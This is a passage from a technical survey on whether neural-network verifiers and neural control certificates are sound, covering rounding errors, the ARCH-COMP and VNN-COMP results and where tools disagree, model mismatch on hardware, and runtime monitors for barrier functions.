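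The replacement certifier computes an upper bound on L using exact fractions. Tobler and colleagues proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, taking a few standard mathematical facts as axioms. The specification still treats the network as a function on real numbers, so in Szász and colleagues' terms the certifier is theoretically sound but not practically sound.

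### From image classifiers to controllers

All of these experiments used classifiers. For a control certificate, some of the problems become less serious and others become worse.

Control has an advantage here because only the controller runs on the machine, not V, so practical soundness depends on the command u. A rounding error in u has the same effect as a small disturbance. If rounding changes the command by at most e, and V' changes by at most G per unit of command, the certificate still holds when its margin is larger than G × e. In the small system, G is 1.8 on the region from 0.1 to 0.9, so the published margin of 0.0038 covers errors of up to 0.002 in a command whose size is at most 1.8. Ordinary single-precision rounding errors are thousands of times smaller than that limit.

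Jia and Rinard had to darken their images to find cases with almost no margin, but every Lyapunov function has such cases near the target, because the required decrease shrinks to zero at the equilibrium. In the small system, in discrete time with steps of 0.01, V = x² falls by about 0.02x² per step close to the target. If V is a network and the verifier can compute each of its values only to within 10⁻⁷, the fall exceeds the combined error of two values only when |x| is above about 0.003. With an error of 10⁻¹⁶, as one might hope for in double precision, this threshold is about 10⁻⁷. The precision of the check therefore limits how small the excluded ball around the target can be.

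Mandal and colleagues' spacecraft certificate also has a thin margin. It guarantees a decrease of only 10⁻⁷ per step, which they verified with Marabou and Gurobi. Jia and Rinard, who also used Gurobi, allowed 3 × 10⁻⁶ for numerical error in their verifier, 30 times that decrease. This is a good reason to recheck the spacecraft result with exact arithmetic, though it doesn't show that the result is wrong, because the networks are different.

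The loop of training and checking adds a further risk, because it stops at the first candidate the verifier accepts. If the verifier wrongly accepts some small class of false candidates, each extra round is another chance to end on one of them.

SoundnessBench's average-pooling bug is unlikely to affect controllers, which rarely process images in this way. But Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN for control certificates, and their queries contain plant equations and other elements that the benchmark lacks. The artificial bug that discards pieces is more relevant, because a control certificate must hold over the whole region and a lost piece leaves some of it unchecked. A saved list of the final boxes would reveal the gap.

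Engineers can also plant counterexamples to test a verifier. Extending the small system's region to 1.0005 makes the claim false, because V' = +0.002 at the new edge. A verifier that accepts the claim has a bug. The test is more informative with the verifier's counterexample search switched off, since that search would otherwise find the bad state before the verifier computed any bounds.

Nearly the same flaw as in Leino and colleagues' program can occur when checking a certificate on a grid, which also depends on a Lipschitz constant. For example, a program might check the false claim that V' is negative for |x| between 0.1 and 1.1, using grid points at ±0.3, ±0.6 and ±0.9. Every state lies within 0.2 of a grid point, and the correct constant is about 6.25, so V' would have to be at most −1.25 at each point. The highest value at these points is −0.164, so the check rightly fails. If the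 program underestimated the constant as 0.8, V' would only have to be at most −0.16, and the false claim would pass. Preciado prevents this by using proven upper bounds on the constant.

### What the remedies cost

Outward rounding and exact arithmetic both protect the verifier from its own rounding errors. Outward rounding takes less computation but sometimes rejects a valid certificate. Preciado's program computes the polynomial coefficients in exact fractions before rounding, and it treats any unresolved comparison as a failure to certify.

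Exact arithmetic can be slow, as it also was in the experiments with exact proof checkers. Tobler and colleagues' certifier took 17 minutes to compute its constants for the digit classifier and 19 hours for a classifier of colour photographs, although it then certified each output in about 8 milliseconds. Jia and Rinard add that everything before the solver, including the bounds on each unit, would also have to be exact, and that the result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic. They knew of no deep learning library that offered exact arithmetic.

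Quantised networks remove rounding from the controller. If all weights and all values passed between layers are multiples of 1/256, every product of a weight and a value is a multiple of 1/65,536, and single precision represents such multiples exactly up to 256. As long as the absolute values of the terms add up to less than 256, adding them in any order gives the same result. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to achieve practical soundness.

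This approach requires training a different controller in this form, which Jia and Rinard described in 2020 as relatively little studied. The controller's commands also change in steps. If the small controller rounds x to the nearest 1/256, it returns zero whenever |x| is below 0.00195, and the plant then pushes the state away from the target. The state stays within about 0.002 of the target but doesn't converge to it.

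The simplest remedy is to require a margin. Jia and Rinard warn against choosing one arbitrarily, for example by verifying robustness up to 0.1 and claiming it up to 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the numerical error is smaller than the difference. A margin works if it exceeds a proven bound on the error. Numerical analysis provides such a bound for ordinary sums. In single precision, the error of adding n products in any order is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 20 products of magnitude no larger than 1, this is at most about 0.000024. Later layers can amplify the error, so the bound has to account for the whole network. In networks like those of Szász and colleagues, which exploit the cancellation of very large numbers, the bound would be enormous and the check would correctly fail. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point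 Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for classifiers.

Larger margins are not always achievable, though. Preciado tried to train metrics that would pass a check on a coarse grid of 121 × 121 points. With a fixed training margin, 19 of 20 runs stalled without a certificate. When the program raised the training margin above what the verifier required, all 20 runs diverged. The metrics became steeper, which increased the Lipschitz constant and therefore the required margin. In the worst case, the constant grew by a factor of almost ten million. On a grid with about 270 times as many points, the same procedure succeeded in 19 of 20 runs.

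Finally, engineers can fix the order of addition. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation is practically sound if it follows the machine's order, number format and rounding rules exactly. *TAO* notes that making large networks reproducible this way takes considerable engineering and slows them down. It is easier for a small controller, which handles one state at a time and can run as a single-threaded program that always adds in the same order. The certificate would then have to name the compiled program as well as the weights, and anyone who recompiled the controller would have to check whether the order had changed.

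## Competitions and repeat runs of published results

Planted counterexamples expose a verifier's mistakes because the right answer is known in advance. Competitions can also expose mistakes, because many verifiers attempt the same problems and may contradict each other. Two annual competitions are relevant to learned controllers. ARCH-COMP has a category for complete closed loops. VNN-COMP, where Marabou's vision-transformer error occurred, covers networks on their own, but some of those networks encode a control certificate.

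### Closed loops in containers

ARCH-COMP is part of a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. According to Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, each team submits scripts and a Dockerfile, a recipe for building a container that holds the team's tool and everything it depends on. A server runs all the submissions on the same hardware and copies them and their results to a public archive.

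Containers matter because a tool can behave differently when the software it depends on changes. The developers of JuliaReach, one of the entrants, found that updates to the Julia compiler had made their old code much slower, and they rewrote parts of it for 2026. Someone running the old code on a new compiler could have hit a time limit and reported a failure to reproduce.

In ACM's terms, the exercise is closest to reproducibility, since the organisers run code that the developers wrote. But the two groups overlap, because Ladner built the submission server and is also one of the developers of CORA, another entrant. The public archive partly offsets this overlap by letting outsiders repeat the runs.

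Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present the results for neural network controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, several of which have more than one variant. All the guarantees cover a fixed time, from one second for a pendulum to 40 for a spacecraft. These are the totals from the four results tables:

| Tool | Variants listed | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
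|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The results from CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never contradict one another. All three tools verified the same ten variants and falsified the same four. One of the ten is an adaptive cruise controller for a car that starts at least 79 metres behind another car, which suddenly brakes. The tools had to show that for five seconds the gap stays above a safe distance, which is about 52 metres at the initial speed.

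*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers these four tools and a fifth, NNV, using the same benchmarks and hardware as before. Sasaki and colleagues describe the verdicts of the four returning tools as essentially unchanged. For CORA and CROWN-Reach, this mainly shows that the results are stable. It is more informative for JuliaReach, whose developers had rewritten libraries that its plant analysis depends on. The new version was also faster, taking 66 seconds instead of 232 on one benchmark and 14 minutes instead of 40 on another.

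The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and how a controller was trained can affect verification more than its size does. For a robot driving around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size whose training used whole sets of states. JuliaReach verified only the second controller.

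### A pendulum that passes and fails

The only conflicts between tools involve immrax. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the angle starts between 1 and 1.175 radians and must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this requirement. immrax refuted it, and Sasaki and colleagues show a simulation in which the angle has not fallen below 1 radian at 0.5 seconds.

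Both verdicts can be right because they are about different closed loops. The benchmark's controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command until the next reading. Because immrax can only analyse a controller that updates its command continuously, its developers changed the problem to use one.

The small system shows how a controller that reacts immediately can do worse than one that reacts less often. Suppose the state starts at 0.5. With continuous feedback, the command −2x weakens as x falls, and the state is at 0.33 after half a unit of time. If the controller instead samples the state once and holds its first command of −1 for that half unit, the state falls to 0.22 because the command does not weaken. Only the sampled controller would meet a requirement to be below 0.3 by then. Something similar may be happening with the pendulum.

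Holding the command for longer has the opposite effect. Close to the target, holding it for a time T multiplies the state by 2 − e^T. Once T exceeds about 1.1, the state overshoots the target and ends up farther away than it started, so the sampled controller fails where the continuous one converges. Euler's method, which ARCH-COMP uses to define discrete-time versions of its benchmarks, would wrongly predict convergence up to T = 2. The competition's control periods are mostly much shorter relative to the motion, so the discrepancy should be smaller, but 0.05 seconds can be enough to change a verdict, as the pendulum shows.

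The three positive results are the relevant ones for a physical pendulum with a digital controller. immrax's positive results need to be interpreted with the same care. It also verified the cruise controller, but with continuous feedback, so that result doesn't confirm the other tools' claim.

### The attitude-control entry

The other conflict may be a reporting error. In the attitude-control benchmark, the other three tools verified that a rotating body stays out of an unsafe set for three seconds. Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as falsified in their table, but write in the text that immrax verified the benchmark. Later they name attitude control as one of the two benchmarks where continuous feedback most visibly changes the outcome. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had already listed it as a disparity in 2025.

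The benchmark's description may have contributed to the confusion. It requires the body to avoid the unsafe set, then gives the aim as showing that "the above specification does not hold". A team that read "specification" as the unsafe set could have entered "falsified" to mean that the body never reaches that set.

The immrax team supplied a trajectory that breaks the rule for the pendulum, but for attitude control they describe only a reachable set. A refutation needs a trajectory that enters the unsafe set, so without one the attitude control entry does not count as evidence against the controller. Anyone with the archived submission could run it and look for such a trajectory.

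### Smaller questions than the benchmark asked

Some other entries cover a narrower problem than the one in the benchmark. CORA's table has a tick with an asterisk for balancing a pole on a cart. According to the text, CORA verified a smaller set of starting states, 40% as wide in each of four dimensions, which is 2.6% of the original volume.

JuliaReach's developers, by contrast, listed two partial results as unknown. They proved the quadrotor benchmark for a starting set 1% as wide as the benchmark specifies in each of six dimensions, and the spacecraft benchmark for half the specified range of initial velocities in both directions. A reader who compares ticks across the tables would therefore credit CORA, but not JuliaReach, for a partial result.

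In the aircraft benchmark, a set of networks advises a pilot whether to climb or descend. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder whichever acceleration the pilot chooses from those allowed. Some tools can't handle all the choices efficiently, so the organisers allow two simplifications, a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration or one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the requirement for the first pilot but found a violation for the second, so the original requirement fails at this climb rate. JuliaReach analysed only the middle choice, so the tick in its results table applies only to that simplification.

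At −19.5 both simplified pilots are safe, but this doesn't answer the original question either. With up to three choices at each of ten steps, there can be up to 59,049 sequences, and the simplified pilots cover only two.

JuliaReach's result for the unicycle benchmark, which models a wheeled robot, also depends on an extra assumption. The benchmark adds a small bounded disturbance to the acceleration, and the developers modelled it as an unknown constant, so the proof may not cover a disturbance that changes during the run.

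No tool verified the spacecraft benchmark as stated. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its nonlinear speed limit, the kind of constraint Mandal and colleagues replaced with linear ones. The ARCH-COMP version also starts close to the limit. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the speed can be 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so the computed reachable set can be only slightly too large before it crosses the limit.

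### How VNN-COMP scores an answer

VNN-COMP is a larger and more competitive event. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,618 problems. The organisers ran the tools on rented cloud machines of similar cost. A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown", and loses 150 points for an incorrect answer.

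For most problems nobody knows the right answer beforehand. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply an input as proof, and the organisers run the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, the tools that answered "verified" lose 150 points each. If nobody finds a valid counterexample, a "verified" answer counts as correct, even if it is a guess.

This means a tool about to run out of time could gain on average by guessing "verified" instead of answering "unknown", as long as other tools proved fewer than one in 16 of these guesses wrong. The risk is small on problems whose counterexamples are hard to find or don't exist.

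One entrant, SobolBox, gave answers that it couldn't prove. It samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values and reports "verified" if the extremes it found stay within the allowed range. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still received credit for 204 of them and reached the maximum score on two benchmarks. Most of these answers are probably right, since other tools proved as many properties on the same benchmarks. On an image-generation benchmark, however, SobolBox received two penalties, as well as credit for nine "verified" answers when no other tool proved more than eight.

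The results on a benchmark of 200 questions about vision transformers are more worrying. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, answered "verified" to all 200, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, proved 123. No tool reported a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. This lowered α,β-CROWN's score to 61.5 out of 100, because scores are relative to the best tool.

ACT may have an unusually good method for transformers, but its results on other benchmarks make this doubtful. On an ordinary image benchmark, ACT proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On a benchmark of distorted digits, where the best tools found eight counterexamples, ACT found one and received seven penalties. The transformer benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all the cases for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.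 Marabou's undetected error in 2023 followed the same pattern. ACT's answers need checking before anyone relies on them, for example by running ACT on the transformers that Zhou and colleagues built with planted counterexamples.

### Near misses

Rounding can make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a small tolerance. But loosening the conditions changes the problem, so one tool could correctly prove a property while the competition accepted another tool's counterexample to it.

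In 2026 the organisers tightened the rule for counterexamples, so the input must now lie exactly within the permitted region. They run the network on that input with fixed software versions on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and tools that answered "verified" are penalised. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives its 10 points, but no other tool loses points.

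In the small system, V' is negative for all |x| between 0.1 and 0.99999. A tool that offered x = 0.99999 as a counterexample to this claim would be wrong, because V' there is about −0.00004, but it would still score 10 points, the same as a tool that proved the claim.

This seems to have happened in a 2026 benchmark on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 questions, giving 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples, so at least one property must have both a credited proof and a credited counterexample. α,β-CROWN received no penalty, so under the rules the counterexample must have been a near miss. It is unclear from the scores whether the property holds by a margin of less than 0.0001 or α,β-CROWN made a mistake.

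Control certificates are especially prone to near misses, because V barely decreases close to the target. In the small system, V' is within 0.0001 of zero wherever |x| is below 0.007. The decrease per step that Mandal and colleagues certified for their spacecraft is a thousandth of the tolerance. The organisers acknowledge that their reference run also used finite-precision arithmetic, so a borderline verdict may differ on other software. Using the same software each time makes the verdict reproducible but doesn't make it correct for the network as a function on real numbers.

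The competition also introduced a new version of its specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0. The old version had no precisely defined syntax, and each team wrote its own program to read it, so tools differed slightly in what they accepted. The new version has a formal grammar and shared parsers. It can also express nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks. With the old version, some benchmark creators had to build part of the property into the network.

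ARCH-COMP has no standard file format for defining its problems. Its organisers distribute the plant equations as ordinary code and the specifications as plain text, and each team translates them for its own tool. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a single file that would contain both, along with the control period and how the controller and plant are connected. With such a file, immrax could have rejected the pendulum problem as unsupported instead of solving a different one.

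### Results on control certificates

Two VNN-COMP benchmarks contain certificates for control systems. One of them, Cersyve, which Isac and colleagues also used to test their smaller proofs, combines a safety certificate with its controller and plant in one network. The verifier must show that, over the entire bounded state space, the certificate respects the safety constraints and the system stays in the certified set once it is there.

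LSNC-ReLU concerns a Lyapunov function V for a drone that moves in two dimensions. Each question covers a ring of states in which V lies between two randomly chosen levels, and the verifier must prove that the stability condition holds throughout it. The table also includes the cruise-control benchmark. Each entry gives the number of properties proved, then the number refuted. A dash means the results list no answers from the tool.

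| Tool | Cersyve (12) | LSNC-ReLU (80) | Cruise control (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6, 6 | 68, 12 | 34, 16 |
| Vibecheck | 6, 6 | 68, 12 | 32, 17 |
| NeuralSAT | 6, 6 | – | – |
| PyRAT | 5, 6 | 0, 8 | 32, 17 |
| CORA | 5, 6 | – | – |
| ACT | 3, 6 | – | – |
| NNV | 1, 4 | 0, 9 | 18, 1 |
| n2v | 0, 6 | – | 23, 16 |

The six valid cersyve certificates have strong support. Three tools proved all six, and two more proved five. In Isac and colleagues' experiments, Marabou had also produced proofs, checkable by a separate program, for five of them. Refuting the six invalid certificates was easier. Even SobolBox and the deliberately basic verifier SuperSimple refuted them all, though neither proved any of the valid ones.

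LSNC-ReLU was much harder, although its network has only 275 parameters. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything, and α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed the benchmark. They also replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that verifiers would not have to handle trigonometric functions. The 68 proofs therefore apply to a model that uses this approximation. Extending them to the drone would require a bound on the approximation error, like the one in Preciado's formula for model error. Both tools also found counterexamples in 12 of the 80 rings, so the Lyapunov function was not verified everywhere.

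### Penalties and what they mean

The 2026 edition also included a version of SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples, with 60 properties to check across two networks. Five tools each proved 14 of them and no tool proved more, so the other 46 are probably false.

- α,β-CROWN refuted 45 and took one penalty.
- Vibecheck refuted 39 without a penalty.
- NeuralSAT refuted 13 and took eight penalties.
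- n2v refuted 14 and PyRAT seven, without penalties.
- CORA and SuperSimple refuted none and took no penalties.

The number of successful refutations is surprising because the attacks that Zhou and colleagues tried in 2024 missed most of their planted counterexamples. Either the search methods have improved or the new counterexamples are easier to find. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed this benchmark, and teams may tune their tools to individual benchmarks, but Vibecheck did nearly as well without that advantage.

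Ladner and colleagues count penalties for false proofs and for missing or invalid counterexamples in the same column. Agate, a new tool, has 955 "incorrect results", which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. A user who relies on "verified" answers would care much less about these errors than about a single false proof. The totals for the other tools, such as 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum, may mix both kinds of error, so they do not measure soundness.

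Competition results also apply only to a particular version of each tool. Most teams identify the exact version they submitted. α,β-CROWN's developers keep a separate competition version and recommend the main one for all other uses. An engineer who follows this advice runs different code from the winning entry, possibly with different settings.

### When tools agree

Suppose two verifiers each accept 1% of false claims. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept about one false claim in 10,000. If half of each verifier's mistakes come from a shared library, this rises to about one in 200. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence when the verifiers share code.

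Competition tools often share code. SuperSimple and ARCH-COMP's CROWN-Reach both use auto_LiRPA, a library whose faulty bounds once caused wrong results in both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. n2v is a new version of NNV by the same team. In ARCH-COMP 2025, NNV relied on CORA to analyse nonlinear plants, so a bug in that part of CORA could have affected both tools.

Vibecheck, which nnenum's maintainers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, came second overall with no penalties. A language model wrote this checker, so the model's mistakes could lead to false proofs, whereas LLM2Cert's language model only proposed certificates that other programs then checked. Vibecheck also uses a central technique from α,β-CROWN, and the model may have learned from the public code of existing verifiers. Its agreement with α,β-CROWN on all 80 LSNC-ReLU questions is therefore useful evidence,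 but weaker than a check by an unrelated program.

The agreement among CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach on the pendulum is more convincing. Three groups developed them, largely in different languages, and each tool bounds the network's output in its own way. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both enclose the plant's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error bound, but they use separate libraries. The same programming error is therefore unlikely to affect all three. But they all start from the same plant equations, controller file and control period. If the benchmark had the wrong mass for the pendulum, all three tools would produce the same wrong result, and rerunning the containers would reproduce it.

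Agreement matters mostly for verified properties, because one carefully checked trajectory is enough to falsify a property. CORA and JuliaReach check the violating trajectory by computing a rigorous enclosure around it, since an ordinary simulation has numerical errors.

As a longer-term goal, VNN-COMP's organisers want to require a proof with every "verified" answer, so that tools have to support positive results as well as negative ones. Answers like SobolBox's would then score no points, and ACT would have to justify its 200 results on vision transformers. The requirement would also exclude many current methods at first, since proofs like Marabou's cover only some of them.

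## Certified controllers outside their mathematical model

If every "verified" answer came with a proof, there would be little reason to doubt the verifier, but the proof would apply only to a mathematical model of the closed loop. The real system can stop matching that model when motors wear out, signals arrive late, sensors drift or engineers retrain the network.

Suppose the actuator of the small system weakens until it delivers only 90% of each command. The controller still computes u = −2x, but the plant receives −1.8x, and the closed loop becomes

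x' = −0.8x + x³.

With the worn actuator, V' at x = 0.9 is +0.0162 instead of −0.308. The certificate covers this point, but a state that starts there moves slowly away from the target at first, then grows without bound within about 2.8 units of time. A verifier would detect a wrong weight in the controller file that had the same effect, but a worn actuator changes none of the files, so rerunning the verifier returns "verified" again.

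### How much error a certificate can absorb

If the effective gain is k, then V' = −2x²(k − 1 − x²). This is negative up to and including |x| = 0.9 only if k is above 1.81, so the certificate holds only for gain losses below 9.5%, and the worn actuator has lost slightly more than that. Stating the limit k > 1.81 would tell users that the certificate excludes this actuator. If gains as low as 1.8 are expected, an author can instead certify a slightly smaller region. For every k of at least 1.8 and every |x| between 0.1 and 0.89, V' is at most −0.012, so this robust certificate covers the worn actuator.

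The earlier disturbance bound, |w| < 0.099, also excludes the worn actuator, because the missing part of the command is 0.2x, which is 0.18 at the edge of the region. It excludes a gain of 1.85 too, even though the certificate is valid for that gain. A bound that describes how the error arises rejects fewer good systems than a single number for all errors, but it is useful only if the real error has that form.

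The controller doubles sensor errors, so they must stay below 0.0495 to keep the disturbance below 0.099. A delay is harder to accommodate because the command depends on an older state. The current state no longer determines the motion, so checking V' at individual states is no longer a valid proof. Near the target, the small system becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 0.6 time units.

Large error bounds make a controller cautious. *Neural Barriers* (2026) simulates a robot near an obstacle under three kinds of force that the model leaves out. Robust barrier functions, which allow for the error from the start, had no violations. Their smallest barrier value was between 5.57 and 10.19, compared with 0.02 without extra force, which suggests they kept the robot much further from danger than necessary. Adaptive barrier functions, which adjust to the error during the run, had a violation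 rate of 42.5% when the force changed over time, even after tuning.

### Proofs that leave out the plant

Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, divided the field into work on the learned component alone and work on the whole control loop. The distinction matters for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose networks Isac and colleagues used to test their proofs. Researchers created those networks by compressing a very large table of advisories by a factor of 1,000. Much of the later verification work checked properties of single networks, such as whether the aircraft is told to turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Proving such a property doesn't establish that the turn comes early enough, or that the advisory one second later won't reverse it.

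Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under the favourable assumptions that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A near mid-air collision means the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

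Bak and Tran changed the controller so that it rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the networks, which leaves a finite number of inputs to try. They divided the collision states into 1,267,200 pieces and worked backwards from each, one second at a time, to find the earlier states that lead to it. If they can trace a collision back to a state outside the system's operating range of about 60,760 feet, the system was active for the whole encounter and still failed to prevent the collision.

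The search found failures in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into it.

They then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved the rounded system safe. The proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. They found a collision at 964 feet per second when using the original networks. The safety proof applies only to the rounded controller, and it checks for collisions only once per second.

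Random simulation would have missed many of these failures. An average of 17 per 1.5 million simulated encounters at constant altitude ended in a collision. In 150 million such encounters, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882. The networks are an early prototype, so these results are not evidence about aircraft in service. The properties proven for the individual networks still hold, but together they do not guarantee collision avoidance.

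### Trials on hardware

In *VertexCBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) trained a barrier function for a mobile robot that moves among pedestrians. The function is used in a filter, which solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the command closest to the planned one that satisfies the barrier inequality. That inequality contains the plant equation, so any error in the equation directly affects the command.

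In ten trials the robot hit nobody, but the barrier value dropped slightly below zero, so the robot briefly left the safe set defined by the barrier function. Derajić and colleagues attribute this to model mismatch. They had enlarged the radii in the collision constraint by a few centimetres, so the robot could leave the set slightly without touching anyone, but they assumed this margin rather than deriving it from a proven bound on the model error. Even if the trials were independent, ten without a collision show only that the collision rate is below 26%, with 95% confidence. They also had no formal proof that the barrier function was valid, and instead validated it by simulating the closed loop from sampled states.

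Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained controllers in simulation for a pole on a cart and for a quadrotor, then ran them on physical machines. Their program trains a controller on a set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, then tests it on new ones. It adds any scenarios the controller fails to the training set. Once a test produces no failures, the program enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process.

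The final regions were 6 times as large as a conventionally certified region for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. The difference in width is much smaller for the quadrotor, because quadrotor models usually have 12 state variables, and in 12 dimensions a region only 1.57 times as wide in every direction has 224 times the volume.

On the hardware, a conventional controller with a mathematical certificate failed when a fan disturbed the system, and the learned controllers were more robust. The certificate holds only under its modelling assumptions, so the failure doesn't contradict it, but it shows that a weaker, statistical guarantee over a wide range of disturbances can be more useful than a strict proof about a narrow model. The statistical guarantee also depends on an assumption, because its disturbances come from a distribution chosen for the simulator. Curcio and colleagues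 also found that controllers from early in training, which had smaller verified regions, transferred less well to the hardware, so the size of the region may help predict performance there.

In both trials, the neural controller lacked a certificate that a verifier had proven over a whole region, so the trials provide no direct evidence of how well the guarantees of tools such as α,β-CROWN or Marabou hold on a physical machine.

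### Checking a certificate during operation

Where engineers can't verify a certificate over the whole region in advance, they can check the part that the system is about to use. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe a monitor that does this for barrier functions made of ReLU units:

1. The monitor measures the state and computes a set containing every state the plant could reach within a fixed time, for any command within known limits. It doesn't need access to the controller.
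2. If the set contains no unsafe states, the system continues.
3. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where the barrier function is zero. Around that point every ReLU unit stays in one mode, so the network is linear and the barrier conditions become linear inequalities.
4. The monitor checks these inequalities, then those of the neighbouring pieces, where one unit has changed mode, and continues along the boundary within the predicted set.
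5. If any piece fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe, such as a switch to a backup controller.

Each check must finish before the next measurement. Its prediction must also extend two measurement intervals beyond the time the fail-safe needs, because the system keeps moving while the monitor is computing.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. For a barrier function with eight layers of 16 units, full verification in advance produced no result within two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for all the networks they tried.

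For a barrier function that full verification had already shown to be invalid, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it predicted 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it predicted 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the predicted set, not that the satellite would have reached that point, so the monitor may interrupt a run that would have been safe. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe may also act too late if the system is already close to the edge of the safe set.

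The monitor also uses the plant equation for its predictions. A weak actuator does not invalidate them, because the reduced commands are still within the known limits. But if the cubic term of the small plant is really 1.3x³, the true state can leave the predicted set when the command is close to its limit.

Comparing predictions with measurements can reveal such errors. Suppose an engineer measures the small system with the worn actuator every 0.1 units of time, accurate to 0.001. From x = 0.9, the model predicts that V will fall from 0.81 to 0.777, but V rises to 0.812. This difference is far larger than the sensor error, so the first new measurement exposes the fault. A monitor that only checked whether V was falling would need a second measurement to confirm the fault. From x = 0.5, that monitor would miss the fault because V still falls, only more slowly than predicted.

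Certificates for plants with random disturbances usually require V to fall only on average, so a single rise in V is weak evidence that the certificate has failed. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) studies this case by keeping 16 trained controllers and their certificates fixed while adding wheel slips, sensor offsets or actuator bias to the simulated plants. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses sequential tests to decide during operation which safety margin a robot may use. E-values are a measure of evidence that stays valid however often someone checks the data, so a test can stop at any time.

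### Repairing a controller from its violations

Data from a monitor can also be used to retrain the controller. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) assume that the plant equation is unknown but that the system can be run. Their first monitor flags every visited state that is unsafe or violates a barrier condition, estimating the barrier function's rate of change from two successive measurements. A second monitor uses a limit on acceleration to estimate how soon a violation could occur, and can flag states earlier. Their method adds the flagged states to the training data and retrains the controller and the barrier function together.

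They tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The table shows the percentage of time each condition held, averaged over 50 further runs.

| Version | Drone outside the unsafe set | Rate condition of the barrier function satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Retrained on unsafe states only | 96.61% | – |
| Retrained with the first monitor | 99.13% | 90.66% |

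Monitoring the barrier function as well as the drone clearly helped, probably because it flags problems before the drone enters an unsafe state. But the repaired function still violated its rate condition more than 9% of the time, so it is not a valid certificate. Yu and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee for the repaired controller, which could in principle be worse than the original, though they never observed this. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time. Even a drone that meets this threshold but spends 6% of its time in the unsafe set could hardly collect the data needed for repair outside a simulator.

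### Certified control

The monitors described so far need the system's state as input. A self-driving car has to estimate its state from camera images and laser scans, usually with large neural networks, and a monitor that relies on the same networks is subject to their errors. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) propose that the main controller give the monitor evidence to justify each action. They call this evidence a certificate too, but it covers one action at one moment rather than a region of states.

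Their main example uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. To continue driving, the controller must show that nothing blocks the lane within the car's stopping distance. In snow, many beams reflect off snowflakes, so the controller runs a filter to remove those points and passes a selection of the remaining ones to the monitor. In the proposed design, the sensor signs its readings, so the controller can leave points out but can't invent them. The monitor then checks that

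- every point is at least the stopping distance away
- the points extend across the full width and height of the lane
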